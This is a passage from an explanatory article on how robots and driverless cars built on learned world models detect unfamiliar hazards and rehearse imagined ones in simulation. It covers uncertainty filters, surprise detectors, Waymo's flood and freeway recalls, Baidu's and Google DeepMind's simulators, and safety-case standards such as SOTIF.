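where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the robot has failed in a known way or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The reachability analysis then works as before, so the filter also steers away from states that lead unavoidably into unfamiliar territory. MOReL similarly treats disagreement as failure, but it does so while training a policy for the task, whereas UNISafe can override a policy that already exists.

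### What the experiments found

In another test with the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 expert drives that stayed clear of an obstacle and 50 random drives. When the car started from 181 difficult points, UNISafe kept it safe in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for the earlier latent filter. Across all starting points from which safety was possible, the two did about equally well (97% and 98%). UNISafe's advantage in recognising unsafe states disappeared when the training data included 500 random drives, suggesting that the uncertainty estimate matters most when data are scarce.

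Next, a simulated Franka arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

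UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode more than a third of the actions. The version that treated randomness as a lack of knowledge failed slightly less often, mostly because it left the task unfinished.

On a real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the earlier filter, but in only 8% with UNISafe. This is good evidence that disagreement can flag risky movements. However, the tower always had the same layout, and the 720 training recordings included 90 failures, so the robot was not facing a wholly new kind of hazard. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and encounters no unknown disturbance.

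### When the networks agree and are wrong

A slippery floor is such a disturbance. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in one zone as it had in training. The networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured the problem in Push-T, a block-pushing task. They trained three predictors of the kind used in DINO-WM, then changed the physics partway through each of 200 runs. The table compares each quantity with its level in an otherwise identical run without the change. "Surprise" is the difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the next camera image.

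| Change | Error in the block's position | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times | 2.08 times | 0.77 times |
| More friction | 1.45 times | 1.30 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | 11.2 times | 5.08 times | 1.00 times |

On the slippery floor, predictions got much worse while disagreement fell. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, less than its 5% false-alarm rate in normal conditions. A change in lighting raised disagreement by 13%, more than any change to the physics did.

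To find the cause, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images in the model's input with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this barely changed the original DINO-WM model's latent prediction error. The model had not been using the block's motion, the main visible clue that a floor is slippery. During training the block moved only when pushed, so the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image.

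If every network ignores the same clue, that clue can't make their predictions disagree, and a larger ensemble won't help. The experiment covers only one task, and the three predictors had much less training than the original model. But the same failure is likely to matter elsewhere, because disagreement reflects how unfamiliar the input is, and a wet floor can look much like a dry one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out a related limit. If the encoder gives a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike.

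Disagreement also becomes less useful at longer prediction horizons, where a warning would leave more time to react. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that rollouts in Dreamer-type models drift towards familiar latent states, so disagreement shrinks while the true error grows. In DINO-WM, Khan and Šiljak found instead that disagreement kept growing over 50 steps, but its rank correlation with the actual error fell from 0.56 at one step ahead to 0.22 by 15 steps.

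### Measuring surprise

Surprise rose with every physical change in the table because it compares a prediction with what really happened. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, define it as

$$S_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the distribution the model predicts for the latent state from its history $h_t$, and $q$ is the distribution after it also receives the observation $x_t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the observation changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart.

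Their method assumes that high surprise comes from a faulty sensor. An agent with several sensors searches for the combination that produces the least surprise and ignores the rest. During training, the researchers switch sensors off at random so that the agent learns to cope without them. An agent with one camera rejects any image that the world model reconstructs unusually badly, by more than five standard deviations. It then relies on its own predictions until it receives an acceptable image.

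In driving simulations with glare, jitter and other faults, the single-camera method scored higher than the alternatives for every type of noise tested. It also raised an average video-quality score from 0.755 to 0.810 when used with Nvidia's video model Cosmos. That score measures how good the generated video looks and how consistent it is, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

It makes sense for an agent to reject surprising input when its camera is broken, but doing so is dangerous when the world has changed. If a pallet falls into the aisle, an agent that dismisses the image as noise will keep planning as though the aisle were clear. Comparing sensors can help, since a fault in one camera should not affect a laser scanner, but a real pallet should be detected by both. In Zollicoffer and colleagues' multi-sensor tests, at least one sensor always worked properly.

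Cao and Bansal instead treat surprise as a sign that the world model is wrong. Their filter keeps a record of recent prediction errors and uses it to set a radius $q$ around the next predicted state. It then judges the action by the worst state within that radius:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\rVert \le q} V(z)$$

Larger errors widen the radius, so the filter steps in earlier. In the slippery zone, it steered the car away from the obstacle.

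Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of the other filters, which included UNISafe. UNISafe did well when the tomato was suddenly jerked, because it detected that the movement was unfamiliar.

The method's statistical guarantee is weak. For a 100-step run with the settings from the hardware trials, it ensures only that the error has at least a 75% chance of staying within the radius on 38% of the steps. It also assumes that the run resembles the calibration recordings, and it does not limit the number of accidents.

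Surprise can also come too late. A robot rolling steadily across a wet floor may notice nothing unusual until it brakes. If it first brakes 0.34 metres from the edge of the dock, its wheels slip and the surprise is large, but it needed to start braking a metre earlier. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) scores detectors by the delay between the first observable sign of a novelty and the alarm, but even an immediate alarm is too late if the accident has already begun when that sign appears.

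### Checking the predictions themselves

A detector that checks the world model's predictions can warn of a problem before the agent acts. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise predicted states that could not follow from the current one, such as an agent passing through a wall. They added random noise to real latent states and taught the network which way to move each state to remove the noise. When the network is given a world-model prediction, the size of the move it suggests measures how implausible the prediction is. Because the latent state has a separate part for each patch of the image, the network can also show which patches are implausible and suggest a correction.

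The researchers tested MEND on DINO-WM in two simulated navigation tasks. In the first two rows, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Locating the faulty patches | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Reduction in error after one correction | 6.4% | 3.0% |

MEND located errors fairly well but corrected only a small part of them. In longer rollouts in the Wall task, it had to correct every step, and it reduced error by 8.2% at the first step but only 3.5% at the ninth. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether the corrections improve an agent's actions.

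MEND also checks only whether a state is possible, so it cannot reliably catch a prediction that is possible but wrong. The researchers tried adding a check for whether the prediction fitted the action, but that check alone did no better than chance.

*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a more visible sign that a world model no longer applies, which is that objects become distorted or disappear in its predictions. In one example, a cooker that was new to the world model vanished from the predicted images, and the robot accepted a plan that would have hit it. The system first predicts the result of a routine movement and uses GPT-4o to identify which objects become distorted or disappear. It removes those objects from the starting image, makes new predictions, and then puts the objects back in the predicted images. If the gripper appears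 to pass through one, the system rejects the plan, so it doesn't have to predict what the collision would do. This made the robot up to three times as successful when new objects were present, but it works only for objects that stay still.

### Can any detector recognise everything unfamiliar?

Detecting the unfamiliar has mathematical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that learn only from familiar examples but must also recognise examples from unknown classes. They call this task learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, can get as close as desired to the best possible performance, whatever the unknown examples are within a specified range.

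*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably is impossible in several settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar examples can overlap. For instance, if a photograph of a floor could equally show a dry surface or an unfamiliar wet one, more photographs of dry floors will not reveal which it is. The result depends on the range of data distributions considered and on the classifiers the algorithm can choose from. The conditions behind some of the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and the paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical cases.

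*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) obtains more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. Still, a detector's success on some unfamiliar situations doesn't guarantee success on the rest, unless engineers can justify assumptions about how those situations will differ from the training data. A good detector for a particular robot remains possible.

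Even a perfect novelty detector would make mistakes about danger. It would flag a harmless new paint colour and miss the dangerous edge of a familiar loading dock. False alarms also add up because a robot makes many decisions. Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe steps. Only about 1% of its alarms will then be for dangerous steps. In one of Cao and Bansal's simulations, UNISafe had the fewest failures after they altered the test conditions, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the robot arm often stalled.

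### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to return the robot to a familiar situation. UNISafe's fallback policy tries to do this, and the planner that Crosby and colleagues tested looks for a short correction that puts the robot back where its normal policy can finish the task. But in Cao and Bansal's simulations, some tasks remained unfinished because the normal policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. They argue that an unfinished task is still better than an irreversible failure, since the robot can try again.

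If even the fallback action leads somewhere unfamiliar, the filter may be unreliable. Seo and colleagues therefore propose a rule with three possible outcomes:

1. The robot carries out the planned action if the predicted next state is safe enough.
2. Otherwise, it uses the fallback action if disagreement about that action is below the threshold.
3. If not, it stops and asks a person for help.

Slowing down is often a good compromise because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 1 metre per second, the robot can stop on the wet floor in 0.34 metres, the same distance it needs on a dry floor at full speed. Halving its speed therefore makes up for losing three quarters of its grip, even if the robot does not know that the floor is wet.

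A robot can also choose actions that should be safe under a range of possible conditions, though that range has to include the conditions it actually encounters. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a filter that considers the worst plausible outcome of each action instead of the average one. In tests with randomly varied physical properties, it had fewer failures and more successes than a filter that used average outcomes.

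Sometimes the robot can gather the missing information. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that forms hypotheses about unfamiliar objects, includes them in its plans and tests them by acting. In one of *EMPIRIC*'s tasks, a robot's simulator wrongly predicted the position of a lifted beam, so the robot measured the beam's tilt before deciding how high to release it. The delivery robot could check for a wet floor by braking with just over a quarter of its full dry braking force, which would make the wheels slip if the floor were wet. The test has to be harmless whether the floor is wet or dry, so the robot should do it far from the edge of the dock.

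Stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops suddenly in traffic may cause a crash, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car with a failed sensor could pull over, but it would then have to steer through traffic using its own predictions. Seo and colleagues' rule stops the robot without checking whether stopping is safe. That is usually reasonable for an arm fixed to a table, but not for the delivery robot on the wet ramp, which would slide even with its brakes on. The alarm is useful there only if it comes before the robot drives onto the ramp.

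## Does rehearsing imagined hazards prepare a system for real ones?

Rehearsal starts long before an agent meets a real hazard, whereas an alarm leaves the agent only the time that remains before the accident. Engineers generate a dangerous scene in a world model, let the agent act in it, and retrain or redesign the agent if it does badly. This can prevent a real accident only if someone thinks of the right hazard, the world model predicts it accurately enough, and the agent's new behaviour carries over to the real world.

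### Who proposes the hazard?

The simplest way to propose a hazard is to describe it in words and have the world model generate the scene. The description can combine anything its writer can put into words, including things that no camera has recorded together. But people tend to write what comes to mind easily. The bias towards dramatic causes of death that Slovic and colleagues described probably affects engineers too, so they may ask for a tornado but overlook a wet ramp.

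Another method, mutation, starts with a recorded scene and changes part of it. If ten factors can each take ten values, a single recording has 90 variants that differ in one factor and 3,645 that differ in two, few enough for a computer to try them all. Mutation would have found the wet ramp, which is one change away from the dry ramp. Hazards that need more changes are harder to find, since each recording has about 1.4 million variants that differ in four factors. Mutation cannot produce the moving ferry deck unless an engineer has put floor movement on the list of things to change.

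A program can also search for the variants that cause failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced a method called adaptive stress testing in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure:

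$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to a failure by step } T$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $p(x_t)$ is its probability. Runs that come close to a failure score better than runs that stay far from one, which guides the search toward failures before it has found any.

The method is good at finding coincidences. Three independent disturbances that each have a 5% chance occur together about once in 8,000 runs, so they are 125 times as likely as a one-in-a-million event. But the search can combine only the disturbances that its designers gave it, and it can exploit the simulator's errors just as a planner does. An engineer can check and discard a failure that could not happen in reality, but the search will never find a real failure that the simulator cannot produce.

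Language models can propose hazards that people have written about, even if hardly anyone has filmed them. The Gemini filter in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* required each scene to contain a hazard and an ambiguity, such as which of several bottles the person meant. It also required that both the picture and the request be needed to judge the danger. Gemini discarded any scene in which it did not recognise a hazard, so it would probably have rejected a kind of danger that nobody had described before, even if the generator had produced one by chance.

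Safety engineers had structured ways to list hazards long before they had world models. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s, a team goes through a plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" to each quantity. For "reverse flow", the team asks what would happen if liquid ran backwards through a pipe. For the delivery robot, "less grip" at the ramp leads to the wet ramp, and "other than a fixed floor" might lead someone to think of the ferry. The guide words can therefore bring in a factor that never varied in any log, which mutation and search cannot do without help. But HAZOP teams usually take one deviation at a time, so they can miss accidents that need several at once. An engineer could also turn each deviation into a prompt for a world model.

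In a premortem, the members of a team imagine that their project has already failed and write down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007 and claimed that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but their experiments examined how people explained events, not whether the explanations were correct. People gave longer explanations, with a higher proportion of specific happenings, when they were told to treat the event as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. A premortem may well produce more concrete ideas for scenes to simulate, but this evidence does not show that it finds the hazards that later occur.

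### A simulator that can render an elephant

In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced a simulator that engineers can control with written prompts. By then its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. According to Waymo, most driving simulators are trained only on recordings from a company's own cars, so they have little data on events those cars have never encountered.

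Waymo avoids this problem by building its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce the data that its cars' sensors would record, including distances measured with laser pulses (lidar). The resulting model combines knowledge from the videos, such as what a tornado looks like, with knowledge of how Waymo's sensors respond to a scene. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a large fire, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. Waymo's cars had never recorded some of these situations, but most of them are familiar to people and probably appear in the video collection.

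Engineers can control the simulator in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. They can rearrange the roads, traffic lights and other road users. They can also use written instructions to change the weather or time of day, or to create a whole scene. The system can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. This combines mutation with prompting, and starting from real footage should keep the result closer to what can happen.

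Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of how accurate the rare scenes are and no evidence on whether practising on them reduces crashes. People can judge the camera images by eye, but few could tell whether the lidar data for an elephant are right. In a flood, still water can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor and leave a hole in the lidar data. A simulator that filled the hole with a solid surface would give the car an unrealistic test.

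It is also unclear how well the simulator predicts what happens next. A prompt can put a flood in the scene without ensuring that the car floats when it drives in. Other video generators tend to turn accidents into ordinary events, so a simulated car might drive through deep water and come out on the other side. The engineers would then conclude that driving through was safe.

### The car that detected the flood

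On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, but nobody was injured (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

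The car did not have to imagine the situation, the first of the four jobs in foreseeing a hazard, because it met the situation on the road. Detection also worked. The failure came later, when the car had to predict what the water would do, judge how serious that was and choose an action. Waymo's filing does not give enough detail to tell which of these went wrong. A car would slow down and continue if it wrongly predicted that it could get through, or if it correctly predicted trouble but gave too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. The first car would need to predict the water better, and the second would need to weigh the danger of driving into it differently. A better novelty detector would not help either car much.

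Slowing down makes sense in many unfamiliar conditions because it shortens the stopping distance. It does little against a flood, since whether a car floats depends mainly on how deep the water is. The US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches of rushing water can carry away most cars. A general rule to be careful can therefore fail when a hazard works differently from the ones the rule was made for.

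The accident happened about two months after Waymo had shown its simulated flood, but it does not show that rehearsal failed. Waymo did not mention the simulator in its filing, and there is no public evidence of whether its engineers had simulated floods on fast roads, or what the simulated cars did if they had. The demonstration showed still water in a residential street, whereas the recall concerns roads with higher speed limits. Even thorough practice on residential streets might have missed a fault that appears only on faster roads.

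On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and map changes. This interim remedy did not rely on the cars making better decisions. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Keeping cars away from likely floods works even if nobody can predict what they would do in one, but it does not cover a flood that does not show up in the weather data.

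### Hazards that are easy to imagine

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 involved much more ordinary situations.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: flooded roads | 3,791 | A car detected floodwater, slowed down and drove on | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June: freeway construction | 3,871 | Cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area | New software and better information about planned closures |
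| November: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes on at least 11 occasions | No freeway driving; permanent remedy in development |
| November: police directing traffic | 4,488 | A car followed an officer's directions, something then obstructed the officer, and a collision followed | New software |

Similar incidents in the June recall seem to have had different causes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that they did not recognise. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first explanation again places the fault after detection, in how the software weighed one danger against another.

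By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless cars had new software that improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. The cars still had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these, but California banned its cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway driving throughout the country.

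Something similar may have happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations the regulator is now investigating happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

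Roadworks and school buses are easy to imagine, and an engineer could add cones to almost any freeway recording. But these hazards come in a huge number of arrangements, and software that handles the arrangements behind one set of incidents can fail on the next. Engineers can check for this by generating many variants of each incident and holding some out of training for a final test. Waymo has not disclosed how it tested the June software, so it is unclear whether its simulator contained the arrangements that caused trouble in the autumn.

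The collision involving the police officer is closer to a truly novel combination. Cars often follow an officer's signals, and people and objects often disappear from view for a moment. When both happen at once, the car has to retain an instruction from someone it can no longer detect. A program that mutates recordings could produce this scene by moving a simulated van between the car and the officer, if someone has included blocked views among the possible changes.

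Recalls do not measure how much simulation has helped overall, because a hazard that a car handles well after practice does not lead to a recall. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Still, the recalls show that a company with an advanced simulator and extensive road experience can fail to prevent repeated errors in familiar kinds of danger.

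### Traffic that reacts

When a test replays a recorded drive, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) gives the example of updated software that changes lanes a second earlier than the old version. Real drivers would adjust, but the recorded ones don't, so the test is no longer realistic.

The Chinese technology company Baidu launched Apollo World on 3 November 2026 to solve this problem for its robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians react to the car under test, and the system generates new camera and lidar data after each of the car's actions. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that the system can also run complete trips. A complete trip includes the decision that caused an emergency, such as a turn into a narrow street two minutes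 earlier, while a test that begins just before the emergency can miss it.

Baidu creates many of its tests by mutation. Its engineers reproduce a dangerous event from a real trip and then vary the weather, the traffic and the behaviour of the people in it, according to DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026), a Chinese column on the project. The company also wants to test events that nobody could stage safely on a road, such as an arguing couple suddenly lying down in the car's blind spot.

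Baidu says the system can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day (*Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026). Each new version of its driving software currently needs an average of more than 700,000 kilometres of road tests, a distance the simulator could cover in about a week. But Apollo Go's cars have already driven over 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, which would take the simulator more than six years. The simulator would add little if it only reproduced the ordinary traffic that the fleet already encounters. It is more useful because Baidu can choose what to simulate. If each test covered only the 200 metres around a hazard, the simulator could run up to 500,000 tests a day.

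Simulating traffic that reacts to the car adds a new source of error, because the reactions are predictions too. Real cyclists might swerve, stop or fall off when a car does something strange in front of them, but recordings contain few such cases. If the simulated cyclist always brakes neatly, the car may learn that strange manoeuvres are safe. Apollo World learned from more than a billion frames of data, but that number is not enough to judge how well it predicts these reactions.

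### Comparing imagined trials with real ones

Google DeepMind's study of the Veo simulator is more informative about accuracy because the team repeated its simulated tests with real robots. The team tested ordinary scenes and four kinds of change: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and a new object for the robot to handle. An image-editing model made each change in a picture from the overhead camera. A version of Veo then generated matching views for the robot's other three cameras, and the simulation started from these images. Afterwards the researchers recreated the scenes as closely as they could with real cloths, toys and objects.

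For the best of the robot policies, the simulator predicted that the toys would do the least harm to performance, the cloth more, and the new objects the most. The real trials gave the same broad picture. The researchers measured the agreement with a score called mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,]$$

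In this comparison, $R_i$ is the real success rate under condition $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator ranked the two conditions in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot succeeds 60% of the time with a small toy and 50% with a cloth in reality, but does better with the cloth in simulation. The violation for that pair is 0.10. The score is the average of each condition's largest violation. It was 0.06, so the simulator's ranking mistakes involved fairly small differences in real success rates. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, although it was calculated from only a handful of conditions.

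The team also compared five policies under each kind of change. The simulator's predictions agreed strongly with the real results for the cloths and toys. With new objects, every policy did so badly that it was hard to rank them, but the videos still showed what the robots were doing wrong. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, one policy reached for a more familiar banana. An engineer could respond by collecting more examples with unfamiliar objects.

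The objects and toys were new to the policies but not necessarily to Veo, which had learned from a vast collection of videos and images before the team adapted it to robots. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a broadly trained world model can test a more narrowly trained policy on objects that were not in the policy's training data. It is much weaker evidence about hazards that are new to both. Waymo's approach also depends on the world model's broader training, since Genie 3 learned from far more varied scenes than the cars' recordings contain.

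The safety tests provide weaker evidence. The real robot did repeat the dangerous behaviour with the hand and the scissors, but the published results are only examples, with no rates of false alarms or missed dangers. Veo still had trouble simulating contact with small objects. Each test also lasted only eight seconds, so it could miss hazards that take longer to develop, such as a fire after a robot leaves a pan on a hot stove.

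### Does practice on generated hazards improve real behaviour?

Finding a hazard in simulation helps only if it leads to safer behaviour. A proper test would be to train two copies of a system that differ only in whether they practise on generated hazards, then compare them on real ones. Ordinary driving supplies too few real hazards for this comparison. If a hazard occurs once every 10 million kilometres, and practice cuts the chance of failing from 20% to 10%, detecting that improvement reliably would take about 200 encounters for each copy, or 2 billion kilometres of driving each. That is more than eight times the distance Apollo Go's cars have driven without anyone at the wheel.

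Neither Waymo's announcement nor the Veo study includes such an experiment. Waymo describes the scenes it can generate, and Google DeepMind's team used its simulator to test policies but did not train them on the hazards it found. Sharma and colleagues provide the nearest evidence from a learned world model, but when their robot practiced in generated video, it was rewarded for succeeding at ordinary tasks, not for avoiding rare accidents.

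Older work with conventional simulators shows more directly that varied practice can carry over to reality. In 2018, OpenAI researchers trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of target positions. When the simulator randomly varied properties such as friction and the block's weight during training, the real hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row. Without the random variations, the median was zero. The simulator did not have to match reality exactly, because the policy had learned to cope with a range of conditions. The result is encouraging for a hazard such as a slippery floor, which lies within a range that engineers can specify. It is less relevant to a flood, where the car has to do something different rather than do the same thing more robustly.

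People who rehearse emergencies can also come to rely on the form in which they rehearsed them. In 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a flight simulator on abnormal events that are a required part of their training. When an event came in the familiar form used in training, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly to one another. When it came unexpectedly, in a form closer to how it might arise on a real flight, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly, because they had learned when to expect the event as well as how to handle it. A robotaxi that meets floods only in tests where a flood is always about to appear could develop the same weakness, so its training should also include harmless wet roads and floods that come late in an otherwise ordinary trip.

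## What can a safety case claim about hazards nobody has listed?

A system that has rehearsed many imagined hazards can still meet one that nobody imagined, and someone has to decide whether to let it operate anyway. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, that decision usually rests on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The main claim in a safety case for the delivery robot might be that it will not injure anyone in a certain warehouse. Smaller claims about ramps, people and loading docks would support it, each backed by tests or calculations. If the argument only addresses a list of known hazards, it gives no reason to believe the robot is safe from hazards that aren't on the list.

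Safety cases are becoming central to the approval of driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts relied more on safety cases, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

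### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. A camera system may misread a scene, or the specification may leave something out, such as an uncommon road sign. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples for the delivery robot.

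| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Driving fast towards the edge of a dock | Driving up a dry ramp |
| Unknown to the developers | A wet ramp that nobody has considered | A floor in an unfamiliar colour |

Once an engineer thinks of the wet ramp, it becomes a known hazard, and the engineer can test it or change the robot. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers must show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The criterion might be no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres. Developers can look for unknown scenarios by varying known ones, exploring real roads and running long fleet tests.

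A safety case can make claims about hazards nobody has listed because developers can list what a vehicle might do wrong without listing every situation that could cause it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses the standard's example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. Testers count every such event during a test drive, whether a road sign, a shadow or something nobody has thought of set it off. In the example, unnecessary braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers.

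The drawback of road testing is the distance it requires. If events occur independently and at a constant rate $r$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $d$ kilometres without one is $e^{-rd}$, which falls to 5% when $d$ is about $3/r$. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 10 million kilometres, a fleet must therefore drive about 30 million kilometres without one. Simulated kilometres can't simply replace road kilometres, because they include only the hazards that the simulator can produce. Betschinske and colleagues compared ways to shorten road tests and found significant gaps in all of them.

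*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, a 2023 review, points out that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard relies on developers writing complete enough specifications before deployment. The standard does require a plan for monitoring vehicles, which can reveal omissions, but only after release.

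### Counting what has happened only once

It is possible to estimate how often new kinds of event will occur without imagining any of them. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of events in the log, $\Phi_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once, and $\hat{M}_0$ is the estimated probability that the next event will be of a new type. If a fleet has logged 10,000 events and 60 types appear only once, the estimate is 60/10,000, or 0.6%. About six of the next 1,000 events should be of types missing from the log.

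This works because each logged event can be compared with the other 9,999 as if it had come after them. Sixty of the 10,000 events would have been of a new type, because their types appear only once in the log. The next real event is in nearly the same position, so its chance of being a new type is about 60 in 10,000.

The estimate can be too low by chance. In this example, a standard bound that makes no assumption about how common each type is allows a true rate of up to about 5.7% at 95% confidence. Developers also tend to check their results repeatedly and stop when the results look good, which makes them more likely to stop when the estimate is too low.

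Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve the stopping problem with an imaginary bet. Suppose a gambler bets that fewer than 10% of an AI agent's sessions will contain a new type of failure. In a simplified version, the gambler's money grows by 5% after a session without a new type and shrinks by 45% after a session with one. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the gambler breaks even on average, because

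$$0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$$

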